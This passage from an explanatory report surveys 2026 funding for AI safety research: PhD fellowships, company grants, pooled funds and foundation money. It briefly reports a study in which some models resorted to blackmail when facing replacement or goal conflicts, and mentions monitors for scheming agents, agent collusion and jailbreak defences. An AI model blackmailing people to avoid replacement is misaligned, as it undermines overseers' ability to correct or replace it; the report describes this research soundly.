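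Only students who qualify for the lower "home" fee, typically British and Irish citizens, can receive the £31,000 stipend. Foreign students can get ordinary studentships, but UKRI's *Guidance for training grant holders* says the number of international awards in each cohort is limited, and the limit varies between research councils. *The UKRI PhD Stipend Increase*, an article on the recruitment site AcademicJobs, puts the limit at 30%, which would allow foreign students at most three of York's 12 places each year.

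A foreign student who gets one of these places may still face a funding gap. The University of Nottingham's *Doctoral Training Programmes* explains that UKRI pays only the home fee, so the rest must come from elsewhere. If a university charged international students £30,000 a year, the gap would be almost £25,000 a year, or £99,000 over four years. Some centres cover the gap themselves. UKRI surveyed its AI centres on how they had applied the limit and covered the difference, so arrangements may vary between centres. Most application deadlines fall between January and March.

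### Salaried posts in continental Europe

In much of continental Europe, doctoral researchers are university employees. They earn a salary with social insurance and pay little or no tuition. Professors advertise the posts, which often last three or four years, and successful candidates usually already have a master's degree. Most posts are open to applicants of any nationality who can get a visa. Professors can advertise at any time of year, so students may not have to wait for an annual deadline.

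The professor normally chooses the topic, because the grant that funds the post has a defined purpose. A student's most important choice is therefore which job to take. Switching to safety research after the contract starts requires the professor's agreement, and may also require the funder's if the new topic falls outside the grant. Posts funded from a university's own budget make it easier to change topic, but they often involve teaching.

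Germany's relAI, a graduate school for reliable AI run by Munich's two large universities, has a theme unusually close to AI safety. Its subjects include safety, security and privacy, so much of its research belongs in the broad count. Students still need a suitable supervisor, but schools like this make it easier to find one.

### The Vitalik Buterin fellowship and its definition of safety

The Vitalik Buterin PhD Fellowship, named after a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, is for students who want to work on existential risk from AI. It is run by the Beneficial AI Foundation and the Future of Life Institute, a funder outside effective altruism but with close ties to the movement. According to the institute's *Technical PhD Fellowships*, the fellowship covers tuition and fees for five years and provides a stipend of $40,000 a year in the United States, Britain or Canada,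 plus $10,000 for costs such as travel and computing. Oregon State University's *AI Existential Safety PhD Fellowship 2026* describes the stipend as "up to $40,000" and lists the $10,000 as part of the annual funding.

The fellowship has two advantages over the general American schemes. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Existential Safety Fellowships*, people of any nationality can apply, and so can current PhD students who would otherwise have no funding for this research. The fellowship could therefore support a second-year student whom the NSF would turn away.

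The institute accepts two kinds of research. One "analyzes the most probable ways in which AI technology could cause an existential catastrophe" and looks for research that could reduce the risk. The other is technical work that could help reduce existential risk from AI "to extremely low levels". Examples include interpretability, preventing AI systems from deceiving their overseers, and protecting advanced AI from cyber-attacks. Applicants can also argue that the field's existing lists of problems are misguided.

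This definition excludes much of what other funders call safety. Work qualifies only if it is part of a coherent plan to reduce existential risk, so preventing collisions by self-driving cars, reducing racial bias in systems that predict reoffending, or making AI systems generally more capable isn't enough by itself. Many of the first Safe Learning-Enabled Systems projects and much of the work that York's centre supports would probably not qualify. Students have to make a case about existential risk even if their technique would also be useful elsewhere. Those who later change topic must stay within the definition to keep the money.

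Fellows must also agree to donate half of their gross pay, including stock options, if they join certain AI companies within two years of finishing the fellowship. These are companies that are racing to build artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can) and aren't pushing for strong binding regulation. The institute names Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, and includes jobs on their safety teams. The published terms give no end date for the donations. A graduate who took a $400,000 job would have to donate $200,000 a year, which would put most people off.

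The institute imposes this condition to keep its fellows free of financial conflicts of interest. Some applicants may consider that a benefit. But AI companies employ many safety researchers and have models that outsiders can't fully examine, so the condition may deter students who believe they could do the most useful research at those companies. The NSF, by contrast, lets its fellows work for anyone.

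The Future of Life Institute's fellowship for PhD students in AI safety was already small when the institute suspended it. The institute lists 17 fellows, with eight from the class of 2022 and two or three from each class since. The last application deadline was 21 November 2025. According to the institute's *Fellowships*, it accepted no applications in autumn 2026 and has no date for restarting. The pause also covers its postdoctoral fellowships and its PhD fellowships on AI governance in the United States and China.

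### Fellowships from companies

Companies such as Google and NVIDIA also sponsor PhD students, usually for shorter periods than the Buterin fellowship. They typically choose students in research areas that interest them, and may offer a mentor or an internship. Safety research can qualify if it fits one of those areas. OpenAI offered a more specialised one-year graduate fellowship through its Superalignment Fast Grants. It was worth $150,000, half for the stipend and half for computing and other research costs.

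Company fellowships suit students who already have a supervisor and a project and need money or computing for a year or two. They are less suitable as the only funding for a whole PhD because the company may not renew them. They also build the ties to industry that the Buterin fellowship discourages. These ties can give a student practical experience and access to models, but may also deter the student from criticizing the sponsor in their research.

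Industry may also gain influence over general doctoral funding. Zhang mentions an NSF pilot in which the agency, universities and companies will share the cost of four-year PhDs. The pilot could pay for more safety students, but its funding would be less independent of industry than the NSF's ordinary fellowship.

The main schemes compare as follows.

| Scheme | What it pays | Length | Who is eligible | Latest deadline |
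|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSF Graduate Research Fellowship | $37,000 stipend and $16,000 to the university each year | 3 years | US citizens, nationals and permanent residents | 20 October 2026 for computer science |
| Defence fellowship (NDSEG) | $43,200 stipend, full tuition and fees | 3 years | US citizens and nationals | 30 October 2026 |
| Hertz Fellowship | Up to $250,000 in total | Up to 5 years | US citizens and permanent residents | 30 October 2026 |
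| UKRI AI training centres | At least £21,805 (£23,805 in London), home fee and research support | 4 years | Home students, plus a limited share of foreign students | Varies by centre |
| Vitalik Buterin fellowship | Tuition and fees, up to $40,000 stipend, $10,000 for research | 5 years | All nationalities | 21 November 2025; now paused |

### What a five-year American PhD costs

Suppose a student's annual expenses are a $40,000 stipend, $30,000 in tuition and fees, and $10,000 in research costs. The total is $80,000 a year, or $400,000 over five years. The stipend and research figures come from the Buterin fellowship, so that fellowship will match the example closely. The tuition figure is an assumption, and many private universities charge much more, at least while students are taking courses.

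| Source | Years covered | Amount towards the $400,000 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSF fellowship | 3 | $159,000 | 40% |
| Assistantship on one three-year grant | 3 | $240,000 | 60% |
| Assistantships throughout | 5 | $400,000 | 100% |
| Buterin fellowship, with $10,000 for research each year | 5 | $400,000 | 100% |
| Buterin fellowship, with $10,000 for research once | 5 | $360,000 | 90% |

The NSF fellow needs another $241,000 over a five-year PhD. During the three years of the fellowship, the university has to waive $42,000 of tuition, and other sources have to provide $30,000 for research and $9,000 to raise the stipend to $40,000 a year. The other two years cost $160,000, which usually comes from teaching or an assistantship. A student who uses the fellowship in the first three years may therefore have to work on the topic of a supervisor's grant while finishing the thesis. Fellows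 can avoid this by saving a year of the award for later.

A defence fellow would receive about $220,000 in stipend and tuition over three years, compared with $159,000 from the NSF, mainly because the defence fellowship pays full tuition. This gap grows at more expensive universities. With tuition of $60,000, the whole PhD would cost $550,000, and the NSF fellowship would cover 29% of it.

The assistantship in the table is expensive for the grant that pays for it. If the university charges 50% for indirect costs on the stipend and research budget, but not on tuition, the grant has to provide another $25,000 a year. Each student then costs $105,000 a year, or $315,000 over three years. A Safe Learning-Enabled Systems award of $800,000 could support two such students for three years and leave $170,000 for everything else.

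Of these awards, only the Buterin fellowship could cover all five years without requiring the student to teach or join a supervisor's project. At $400,000 each, all 17 fellowships would cost $6.8 million. The NSF would spend the same amount on 43 of its fellows, fewer than 3% of the 1,500 it expects to choose for 2027. Even a small share of general PhD funding could therefore exceed everything this AI safety fellowship has paid.

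### Is general PhD funding a hidden subsidy?

The arithmetic gives some support to the claim that general PhD funding is a large hidden subsidy to AI safety research. At $80,000 a year per student, the 2023 estimate of academia's contribution would pay for fewer than three students at its low end ($220,000), 12 or 13 at its best guess ($1 million), and 800 at its high end ($64 million).

For a broad count, the best guess now looks too low. York's centre should have had about 36 students by autumn 2026, if it filled its 12 places in each of three years. At the minimum stipend and fee, they would cost about £970,000 a year, or roughly $1.3 million at the exchange rate used earlier for the Alignment Project. Even before research costs and higher stipends, that would be more than the best guess for the whole academic world in 2023. York would add much less to a narrow count.

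The NSF's contribution is harder to estimate because its fellows can change topics, and the field they name on the application doesn't show whether they work on safety. The 2025, 2026 and 2027 classes should contain about 5,500 fellows across all subjects. If 1% of them worked on AI safety and all used their awards at the same time, the NSF would spend $2.9 million a year on safety. At 5%, it would spend $14.6 million. The higher share seems unlikely under a narrow definition of AI safety, because many of the eligible subjects have nothing to do with AI.

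Even the higher figure is only about 1.5% of what Coefficient Giving expected to commit to AI in 2026. But 5% of the fellows would be 275 people, almost half the estimated number of full-time technical safety researchers in 2025 (600). PhD students cost less than staff at a nonprofit or company, so the subsidy is much larger when measured in people than in dollars. Many of the students are still learning to do research, though, so they wouldn't produce as much as the same number of experienced researchers.

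General funding can also help the field years later, without the funder knowing at the time that it is supporting future AI researchers. Two of Anthropic's founders, Dario Amodei and Jared Kaplan, were Hertz Foundation fellows. Their PhDs were in physics, so counting the fellowships as AI safety funding would be misleading. They are also two well-known examples from a network of more than 1,300 people, so they are weak evidence of how often this happens.

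Calling some of this money a "subsidy" can exaggerate how much safety research it pays for. A teaching assistant earns the stipend by teaching and may have only half the working week for research. In that case, counting the whole stipend would overstate the research funding twofold. An assistantship on an unrelated grant may pay for even less safety research if the student does it only on the side.

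The number of suitable supervisors limits AI safety PhDs more than the number of fellowships does. A student with their own funding still needs a professor who understands the topic and wants to supervise it. Six of the 17 Buterin fellows are listed at the University of California, Berkeley, three at Oxford and two at Stanford, although the fellowship can be used at many other universities. This concentration is consistent with a shortage of suitable supervisors, but those universities are also strong in AI generally, and the institute may have preferred applicants who went there.

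More PhD funding can eventually produce more supervisors. Zhijing Jin, a 2022 Buterin fellow, is now an assistant professor in Toronto, and the Future of Life Institute lists 11 papers from her group. But few fellows will become professors, and even the fastest take several years to start supervising students.

Computing costs limit which safety topics a general fellowship can support. The NSF award includes no research budget for the student. The Buterin fellowship's $10,000 would buy about 4,000 hours on one advanced chip at an assumed $2.50 an hour, or about three weeks on a machine with eight chips. That is enough for experiments on small models or parts of an interpretability project, but not for training a large model. Students who want to run larger experiments need support from a well-funded supervisor, a company or a public computing scheme. A general fellowship is therefore most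 useful to theorists and students who work with small models.

Admissions are also slow. Someone who decided in December 2026 to start a PhD on AI safety had already missed that year's deadlines for the three American fellowships. If they applied in October 2027, they would start in autumn 2028 and finish around 2033. NSF's *Accelerated Bachelor's to PhD (AccelPhD)* is a new pilot for shorter routes to a doctorate, but universities have to design the programmes first, and their initial proposals are due in March 2027.

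Students already on a PhD programme can switch to safety much faster. If they have department money, a Hertz award or an NSF fellowship in a related field, they may need only their supervisor's agreement. Most of the hidden subsidy probably reaches the field through students like these, who enrolled to study something else. It is unusually independent of EA-aligned donors, because professors and general fellowship panels chose the students before they worked on safety.

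Donors would find that independence harder to replace than the money. Supporting 800 students for a year would take only about 6% of Coefficient Giving's expected commitments for 2026, but a donor who did so would also gain a say in which students and topics to support. The students who most need new money are those who become interested in AI safety after their first year, while being paid from a supervisor's grant for unrelated work. They are too late for the NSF fellowship and almost certainly too late for Hertz. The Buterin fellowship is suspended, so their best chance is usually a supervisor who can move them to another source of funding.

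## What AI companies pay outside researchers to do

PhD fellowships are a small part of what AI companies offer safety researchers they don't employ. Companies also give cash grants, run fellowships that last a few months, hand out credits for their own services, and pay into funds shared with other donors. A researcher can live on a cash grant or a fellowship, but not on credits. In return, a company may get anything from a say in which projects go ahead to the right to approve papers before publication.

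### OpenAI's cash grants and what followed

In 2023, OpenAI and Eric Schmidt launched *Superalignment Fast Grants*, a $10 million programme of cash grants. OpenAI offered $100,000 to $2 million to academic labs, nonprofits and individuals, and promised a decision within four weeks of the deadline. Applicants needed no experience in alignment.

The programme was about AI systems more capable than people. Developers train current models partly on human ratings of their answers, but a person can't reliably judge whether a million lines of complicated code are safe to run. OpenAI wanted to know whether a weak supervisor can control a much stronger model, a problem it calls weak-to-strong generalization. It also sought research on interpretability and on using AI to help people check other AI systems' output.

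University of Oxford's *Oxford Engineers Secure Prestigious OpenAI Grant for AI research* (2024) puts the acceptance rate for the OpenAI grants below 2%. The Alignment Project's rate was about 7.5%. Philip Torr, a professor of engineering, was the principal investigator on Oxford's grant, but the money was for doctoral student Constantin Venhoff's own interpretability agenda, which was the core of the proposal.

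OpenAI no longer had a Superalignment team when Oxford announced the award in November 2024. The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (2026) reports that the company had promised the team 20% of its computing power over four years, then dissolved it in May 2024 after both leaders left. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI disbanded a successor team in February 2026. Nothing in Oxford's announcement suggests that the Superalignment team's end affected the grant, but grantees had lost the people inside the company most likely to use their results or argue for a second round. Anthropic has since listed Leike and Collin Burns, another contributor to the Fast Grants announcement, as potential mentors for outside researchers.

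OpenAI still gives cash, including £5.6 million for the Alignment Project, but some of its newer funding is for other subjects. *OpenAI funds new think tank projects* (Chalfant, 2026) reports $1 million for 14 projects on the economic and social effects of AI, an average of about $71,000 each. Most of these projects would probably not count as AI safety research, even under a broad definition.

### Fellowships that can lead to a job

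Anthropic says more than 200 people have taken part in its fellows programme since early 2025. Fellows work full-time for four months on safety questions that the company considers a priority. Mentors from Anthropic propose projects, and each fellow chooses one and helps to shape it. Fellows don't need a PhD or previous publications.

The pay is high by academic standards. For the cohorts starting in May and July 2026, Anthropic offered fellows a stipend of $3,850 a week, plus about $15,000 a month for computing. Over four months, the stipend comes to roughly $67,000, nearly twice what an NSF fellow receives in a year, and the computing to $60,000. If all 200 fellows had received these amounts, the programme would have cost about $25 million, two and a half times the Fast Grants budget, but earlier cohorts may have received less.

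Applicants need permission to work full-time in the United States, Britain or Canada, and Anthropic doesn't sponsor visas for fellows. A doctoral student would normally have to take leave, and a foreign student might not be allowed to accept a fellowship.

Besides the research, the main benefit to Anthropic is an extended chance to assess possible employees. It prefers applicants who would be interested in a full-time job there, and says over 35% of past fellows have joined the company. If that share held for all 200 fellows, Anthropic would have hired more than 70 people this way, over a tenth of the field's estimated technical staff in 2025. The Buterin fellowship, by contrast, discourages its fellows from taking such jobs.

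Over 65% of Anthropic fellows have published research from their fellowship. A University of Chicago listing, *Anthropic Fellows Program*, gives a figure of over 80% for one earlier cohort, but recent fellows have had less time to publish.

OpenAI's newer Safety Fellowship is similar in form. OpenAI (2026) announced it in April as a pilot that would run from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027. Fellows get a monthly stipend, computing support and mentoring, and must produce something substantial, such as a paper, a dataset or a benchmark (a standard test for comparing models). The announcement doesn't give the stipend's size. Fellows can work remotely or in Berkeley at Constellation, an organisation that also recruits for Anthropic's programme. They get credits for OpenAI's API, the paid interface through which outside developers use its models, but no access to internal systems.

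OpenAI announced the fellowship hours after *The New Yorker* reported on the company's dissolved safety teams. The timing is weak evidence of motive, because OpenAI must have prepared the programme earlier. The Next Web raised a more useful question, whether an outside fellowship can replace research inside the company. It can't replace work on unreleased models if fellows only have the access that OpenAI sells to customers.

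### Credits and the right to approve a paper

Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company led by Mira Murati, pays for safety research entirely in credits. Its *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers grants of up to $50,000 for research on open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Researchers spend the credits on Tinker, a service for training such models on the company's computers. eWeek's *Mira Murati’s AI Lab Releases Its First Product Called Tinker* describes Tinker as the company's first product, so these grants also bring it users.

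$50,000 of computing is substantial for a PhD student who already has a stipend. It is five times the Buterin fellowship's $10,000 research allowance. But unused credits expire after 12 months, and the company pays no indirect costs. If a university insists on charging them, the researcher has to get a waiver, find other money or withdraw.

The conditions on publication are more restrictive. Thinking Machines Lab's *Safety Research Grant Program Terms & Conditions* (2026) lets researchers own their results and requires an open licence for anything they publish. However, they need written approval before publishing anything from the project that mentions the company or is based on materials it provided. These materials appear to include the company's services, in which case almost every paper from the programme would need approval.

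If a researcher uses the credits to show that anyone can cheaply strip the safeguards from Inkling, the company's own open-weight model, she must send the company her paper and wait for an answer. The terms set no deadline for that answer. Whether or not she publishes, the company may use her results to train and improve its products, permanently and without paying her. It also owns any feedback she gives on its services.

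The company may never use the approval clause to block a paper. The programme opened in August 2026, so it doesn't have much of a record yet. Researchers who apply through an institution may also be able to negotiate, because a separate funding agreement would override the standard terms. A university research office would have good reason to ask for such an agreement.

Thinking Machines does give cash for other research. According to a copy of a separate call on Granted AI, it offered several grants of $100,000, each with another $25,000 in credits, for work on models that communicate with people in real time. The company had just previewed such models. A project in that area could therefore pay for a student or assistant as well as computing, while a safety project had to find money for salaries elsewhere.

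### Two pooled funds

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, set up its AI Safety Fund in October 2023 with just over $10 million. The Forum's *AI Safety Fund* names the contributors but not how much each gave. They are Jaan Tallinn, Schmidt Sciences, two older foundations (Packard and Patrick J. McGovern) and four companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google). Tallinn's contribution means that some of the money is EA-aligned.

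The AI Safety Fund invited its first grantees in 2024 instead of holding an open competition. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*, the fund supported only research on deployed versions of models in that round, so grantees could not use the money to look for dangers in models that companies had yet to release.

The Meridian Institute, a separate organisation, administered the grants at first. In June 2025 it announced that it was closing, and the forum took over, so an association of AI companies now directly manages money meant for independent research on those companies' models.

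In December 2025, the forum announced 11 more grants worth over $5 million, selected from more than 100 proposals. The average was at least $450,000, about the same as for the Alignment Project. According to Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, four went to universities and the rest to other organisations, including FAR.AI and Apollo Research, which is building monitors to catch AI agents that scheme against their users. The last open call had closed 11 months earlier. The forum plans to spend the remaining money on narrow projects that address urgent bottlenecks, so the fund looks more likely to run out than to grow. At their late-summer 2026 revenue rate, OpenAI and Anthropic together earned more than the fund's original $10 million in an hour.

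The second pool is newer and includes a government agency, the UK's ARIA. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) announces a funding call of up to $10 million with ARIA, Schmidt Sciences and the Cooperative AI Foundation, supported by Google.org, Google's philanthropic arm. DeepMind doesn't say how much each organization is contributing.

Researchers funded by the call will study what happens when many AI agents from different organisations interact. Each agent may be safe on its own, but a large group could collude or set off a burst of economic activity that nobody intended. The four priorities are realistic test environments, the behaviour of agent networks, the systems that agents use to establish identity and make commitments, and ways to monitor and control large groups of agents.

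The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* describes two award sizes, up to $300,000 and from $300,000 to $1 million, both for one to two years. Universities and nonprofits anywhere could apply by 8 August 2026. Companies could join a project but not lead it. Schmidt Sciences runs the process, limits indirect costs to 10% of the award on the projects it funds, and normally leaves intellectual property with the recipient.

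The money can support PhD students, but not for a whole degree. Schmidt Sciences usually pays for long projects through a series of one-year gifts, and each later gift depends on progress. It can pay for several years in advance if a university's rules require this for a postdoc.

The main programmes compare as follows.

| Programme | What the researcher gets | What the company keeps or controls | Status in autumn 2026 |
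|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment Fast Grants | $100,000 to $2 million in cash | Choice of topics and projects | One $10 million programme, launched in 2023 |
| Anthropic fellows | About $67,000 in stipend and $60,000 in computing over four months | Project proposals, mentoring and a chance to recruit | Rolling applications |
| OpenAI Safety Fellowship | Stipend, computing and mentoring for almost five months | Choice of fellows; no access to internal systems | Pilot due to end in February 2027 |
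| Thinking Machines safety grants | Up to $50,000 in credits | Approval of many papers and a permanent licence to use results | Launched in August |
| AI Safety Fund | At least $450,000 on average in the second round | Management through the industry association | Remaining money for narrow projects |
| Multi-agent safety call | Up to $1 million over one to two years | A joint say in selection | Decisions due in autumn |

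### How closely the topics follow the products

Thinking Machines announced its safety grants soon after releasing Inkling and a smaller model with open weights. Among other topics, it wants research on removing hazardous information from training data and on safeguards that survive when someone retrains a model. Both would make its release policy easier to defend, but it also welcomes contrary evidence, including proofs that lasting safeguards are impossible.

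Anthropic has used fellows' work directly. One fellow developed a way to use only a few examples to block whole classes of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. Anthropic calls this method a key component of the protections on its more dangerous models. Google DeepMind would also benefit from research that made people willing to let agents from different companies do business together.

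The AI Safety Fund has mostly paid for tests of dangerous abilities. Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF* describes the Virology Capabilities Test, in which the nonprofit SecureBio poses 322 questions on practical problems in virus research. Companies need such tests to decide how strictly to guard a model. Regulators and academics can use this one too, so a company's interest in research doesn't make it less valuable to the public.

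Some of the research has little obvious commercial use. The Fast Grants funded research on controlling AI systems that did not yet exist, and Anthropic's fellows can study whether AI systems have welfare. In one project, fellows tested 16 leading models from several companies in a simulated workplace, and some models resorted to blackmail when they faced replacement or a conflict with their goals. Anthropic published these results, which suggests it did not want only flattering ones.

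It is harder to tell whether a company's money adds research or pays for work the company would have done anyway. Applicants to the multi-agent call are asked to explain why commercial interests are unlikely to solve their problem. The published terms of the other calls include no comparable test. Anthropic might have had to develop a new jailbreak defence for its own products even without its fellows. A study of how rival companies' agents interact is less likely to happen without outside money, because no single company is responsible for the result.

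None of these programmes lists among its priorities how well AI companies keep their safety promises or whether they should build certain systems at all. The multi-agent call excludes research that advocates a specific policy, as do the NSF's fellowships. Researchers who want to study the companies themselves will probably need other funders.

### Conflicts of interest and the need for access

A company can influence research without censoring anyone, by choosing projects whose likely results suit it. Researchers may also avoid subjects that could jeopardize a renewal or a job. This is a real concern for Anthropic's fellows because the company hires them at a high rate, although many apply because they already want to work there. The approval clause at Thinking Machines gives that company more direct control. These terms could bias research, but we can't tell from them how often that happens.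 In one clear case, the blackmail study, fellows published an uncomfortable result.

Other funders can buy computing for independent researchers, so the usual reply that only companies can provide the advanced models and large computers they need is mostly wrong about computing. Open Philanthropy's 2025 *A Call for AI Safety Research*, worth about $40 million, offered to pay for API credits. MATS, a nonprofit, gives its fellows $8,000 a month for computing during a ten-week programme, along with mentors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. A company with spare machines can still provide computing more cheaply, and few other funders could pay for experiments on the scale of training a frontier model.

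The need for access is a much stronger justification for company funding when it means access to unreleased models, internal tools and training records, which nobody outside the company can buy. But most of these programmes don't provide it. OpenAI's fellows get no internal access, Anthropic's fellows mostly use public APIs and open models, and the AI Safety Fund initially restricted its grantees to deployed models. The need for access therefore does little to justify the conflicts of interest in current company funding.

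OpenAI offered closer to real access in November 2026, when it announced that staff from four outside organisations would become "embedded assessors". Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had said he would grant "employee level" access. Huo (2026), in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, found the pilot much more restrictive than Altman had described. According to a repost of the article on Head Topics, Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said only two of the organisations seemed able to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangement over time.

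Apollo Research, one of the four assessors, also has a grant from the AI Safety Fund, to which OpenAI contributed. Such an organisation could lose both access and a source of money by criticising the company too harshly. Companies could reduce this conflict by granting access and leaving others to pay the researchers. MATS already partly separates the two, since company employees mentor participants while the nonprofit runs the programme and pays the stipends.

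## Private foundations and new AI wealth

Foundations are an alternative to company money, but those outside effective altruism have so far spent little on AI safety research. Much more money may be coming, mostly as shares in OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Small programmes at established foundations

Schmidt Sciences made 27 grants worth $10 million in its first AI safety science programme, an average of about $370,000. Coefficient Giving listed 226 grants for 2025 in its two relevant funds, with an average almost five times as large. Schmidt Sciences mainly supports academic research, so its grants are useful for doctoral students. If it limits indirect costs to 10%, as in its multi-agent call, an average grant could pay for about four years of a doctoral student's funding at the $80,000 a year used earlier. It has since opened another call and may give an estimated $20 million in 2026.

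The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that also works on nanotechnology, longevity and space, gives smaller grants and more practical help. Its *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* programme offers office space and computing as well as money, with grants typically between $30,000 and $100,000. Individuals, teams and organisations can apply, though companies have to explain why they need a grant. The institute strongly prefers people who will work in person at its hubs in San Francisco or Berlin, and considers requests for money alone only in exceptional cases. The latest deadline was 31 October 2026, with decisions about three months later.

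Only part of this programme is safety research. One of its three areas covers ways for people and AI systems to cooperate, insurance against AI risks, and independent institutions that assess those risks. Another covers computers owned by individuals or communities. The third includes automated nanotechnology and whole-brain emulation. The institute judges all proposals partly by how much they would reduce existential risk from AI, an aim it shares with EA-aligned funders, though it supports a quite different mix of causes. It also wants projects that use AI as their main tool and produce results within one to three years. A student could use a grant for an experiment or a software tool, but it would be a poor fit for a five-year thesis in alignment theory.

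The older American foundations are much richer than the Foresight Institute, but most of their AI grants concern the technology's effects on society. Leaders of the Ford Foundation and Omidyar Network give examples in Observer's *The Case for Investing in Responsible A.I* (2024). Ford's examples include the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigned against compulsory facial recognition at the IRS, and a fund for disabled people's leadership in technology. Omidyar supports Humane Intelligence, which works with companies on the safety and ethics of their products. A broad count of AI safety funding might include the Humane Intelligence grant but would exclude most of the others.

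Two other established foundations, Packard and Patrick J. McGovern, have paid for technical safety research through the AI Safety Fund, but neither is likely to have given more than a few million dollars.

Ford, Omidyar and the Nathan Cummings Foundation, which have no roots in effective altruism, bought shares in Anthropic. Ford and Omidyar described the purchase as an investment that could earn a return and serve their missions. The shares give all three foundations a financial interest in Anthropic's success, though they don't make the foundations' grants EA-aligned.

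### The OpenAI Foundation's wealth and its spending

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. After it set up a for-profit business in 2019, the nonprofit's annual expenses fell from $51 million to $3.3 million, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026). In October 2025, OpenAI completed a restructuring that gave the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, 26% of the company. OpenAI valued the stake at about $130 billion. The foundation can also appoint the company's board.

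A later tax filing gives a higher figure. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a New York Times report that the foundation had about $140.2 billion in equity and rights to another $26.8 billion of shares at the end of 2025. The foundation had started the year with $14 million.

In March 2026, the OpenAI Foundation promised to give at least $1 billion over the next year across all its causes, or 0.6% of its $167 billion in assets. American law generally requires private foundations to distribute about 5% of their assets a year, which would be more than $8 billion in this case, but the OpenAI Foundation isn't legally a private foundation. It has also pledged $25 billion for health and AI resilience but hasn't said when it will spend the money, which would last 25 years at $1 billion a year.

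By early December, the foundation had approved $1 billion in grant commitments over eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构*, a Chinese news item about the same filing. It had therefore met its commitment target but had not yet paid out much of the money.

Much of the billion is for causes other than safety. In April the foundation announced $100 million for life sciences, and OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) lists 163 American nonprofits that will share $50 million for community services, the arts and local journalism. The grants of over $130 million for AI resilience are the most relevant to safety research.

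### What "AI resilience" includes

Zaremba, in *Resilience in the age of AI*, compares AI with fire and electricity, which became safer as societies added fire departments, building codes, circuit breakers and independent testing. He says OpenAI's early team thought a good outcome depended mainly on solving the technical alignment problem. The foundation now considers alignment only part of what is needed. Its resilience programme starts with four areas:

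- *Bio-resilience* aims to prevent engineered pandemics. It favours defences that work against any pathogen, such as protective equipment and indoor air cleaning.
- *Cyber-resilience* helps important organisations with small security budgets defend themselves against attacks that use AI.
- *AI model safety* covers whether models are truthful, reliable and aligned with what people intend.
- *AI's impact on young people* supports independent research on children's relationships, learning and development.

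AI model safety belongs in both a narrow and a broad count of AI safety research. Biological and cyber defences may reduce catastrophic risk from the misuse of AI, but air filters, for example, don't make AI systems safer, and most research on air filters would fall outside both counts. Research on young people is mainly about social effects, though some of it could lead to safety standards for chatbots.

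The foundation has not said how it will divide the money. If each area received a quarter of the $130 million, AI model safety would get about $33 million. That would be more than three times the size of Schmidt Sciences' first programme, but about 3% of what Coefficient Giving expected to commit to AI in 2026. With that split, counting the whole resilience budget as AI safety research would overstate the foundation's funding for the field by a factor of four.

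The OpenAI Foundation said in its March plan that it wanted the model safety money to support independent testing, industry standards and foundational research. Independent testing could include finding faults in OpenAI's own products, so it will be informative to see whether the foundation funds people who do that.

### The safety grants that can be traced

The foundation is known to have funded very little safety research. Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) reports that the foundation gave away $7.6 million in 2024, including $1 million for the AI Safety Fund and $950,000 to the University of California, Berkeley, for "superalignment" research. Kindora's *Apply for Support for Community-Led Hackathons*, an entry in a commercial grant database, lists another $950,000 for Carnegie Mellon University. It dates both university grants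 to 2025, but Observer found the Berkeley grant in the 2024 tax data, so the database may be using the filing year.

These three grants total $2.9 million. The two university awards seem, from their label, to have been part of the company's Superalignment Fast Grants. If so, adding them to that programme's total would count them twice.

In 2025 the nonprofit gave away about $41 million. Of that, $40.5 million went to 208 organisations under an initiative for community groups, leaving at most about $1 million for everything else, including safety.

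When the OpenAI Foundation named its 2026 community grantees on 1 October, it had announced nothing on AI resilience since its June essay. It may already have paid some model safety grants, since the payments reported in December cover all causes. Without a list of recipients, outsiders can't tell whether it is supporting new research groups or adding money to ones that Coefficient Giving already funds.

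The OpenAI Foundation's leaders include company insiders, such as Zaremba, and experienced members of the safety field. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who has worked at CAISI, joined its board in September. Jacob Trefethen, who runs the life sciences programme, came from Coefficient Giving. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, says the two organisations compare notes and work on many of the same issues, according to The Next Web's *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (2026).

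The foundation is still not EA-aligned by the choice test, because Zaremba and the board can overrule the movement's priorities. Christiano's appointment probably makes it better at judging alignment research, but it also means that researchers who have failed to persuade the existing field may face some of the same objections there.

### What Anthropic's shareholders have promised

Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 valued the company at $1.5 trillion. Its seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which was worth $112 billion at the listing price, according to an Associated Press report carried by the American broadcaster KSL. In early 2026, when the company was valued at $380 billion, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* put the pledge at $37.8 billion, using Forbes' estimate of each founder's stake.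 Nearly all of the increase comes from the company's share price, which could also fall.

The pledge doesn't commit the founders to AI safety. The Treasury secretary said at least one of them planned to give to Trump Accounts, an American savings programme for children.

In October 2026, shortly before the listing, Anthropic announced a separate Public Benefit Fund. The company intends to give the fund 5% of its shares, worth $75 billion at the listing price. Olson (2026) gives a figure of $100 billion in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, assuming a listing at $2 trillion.

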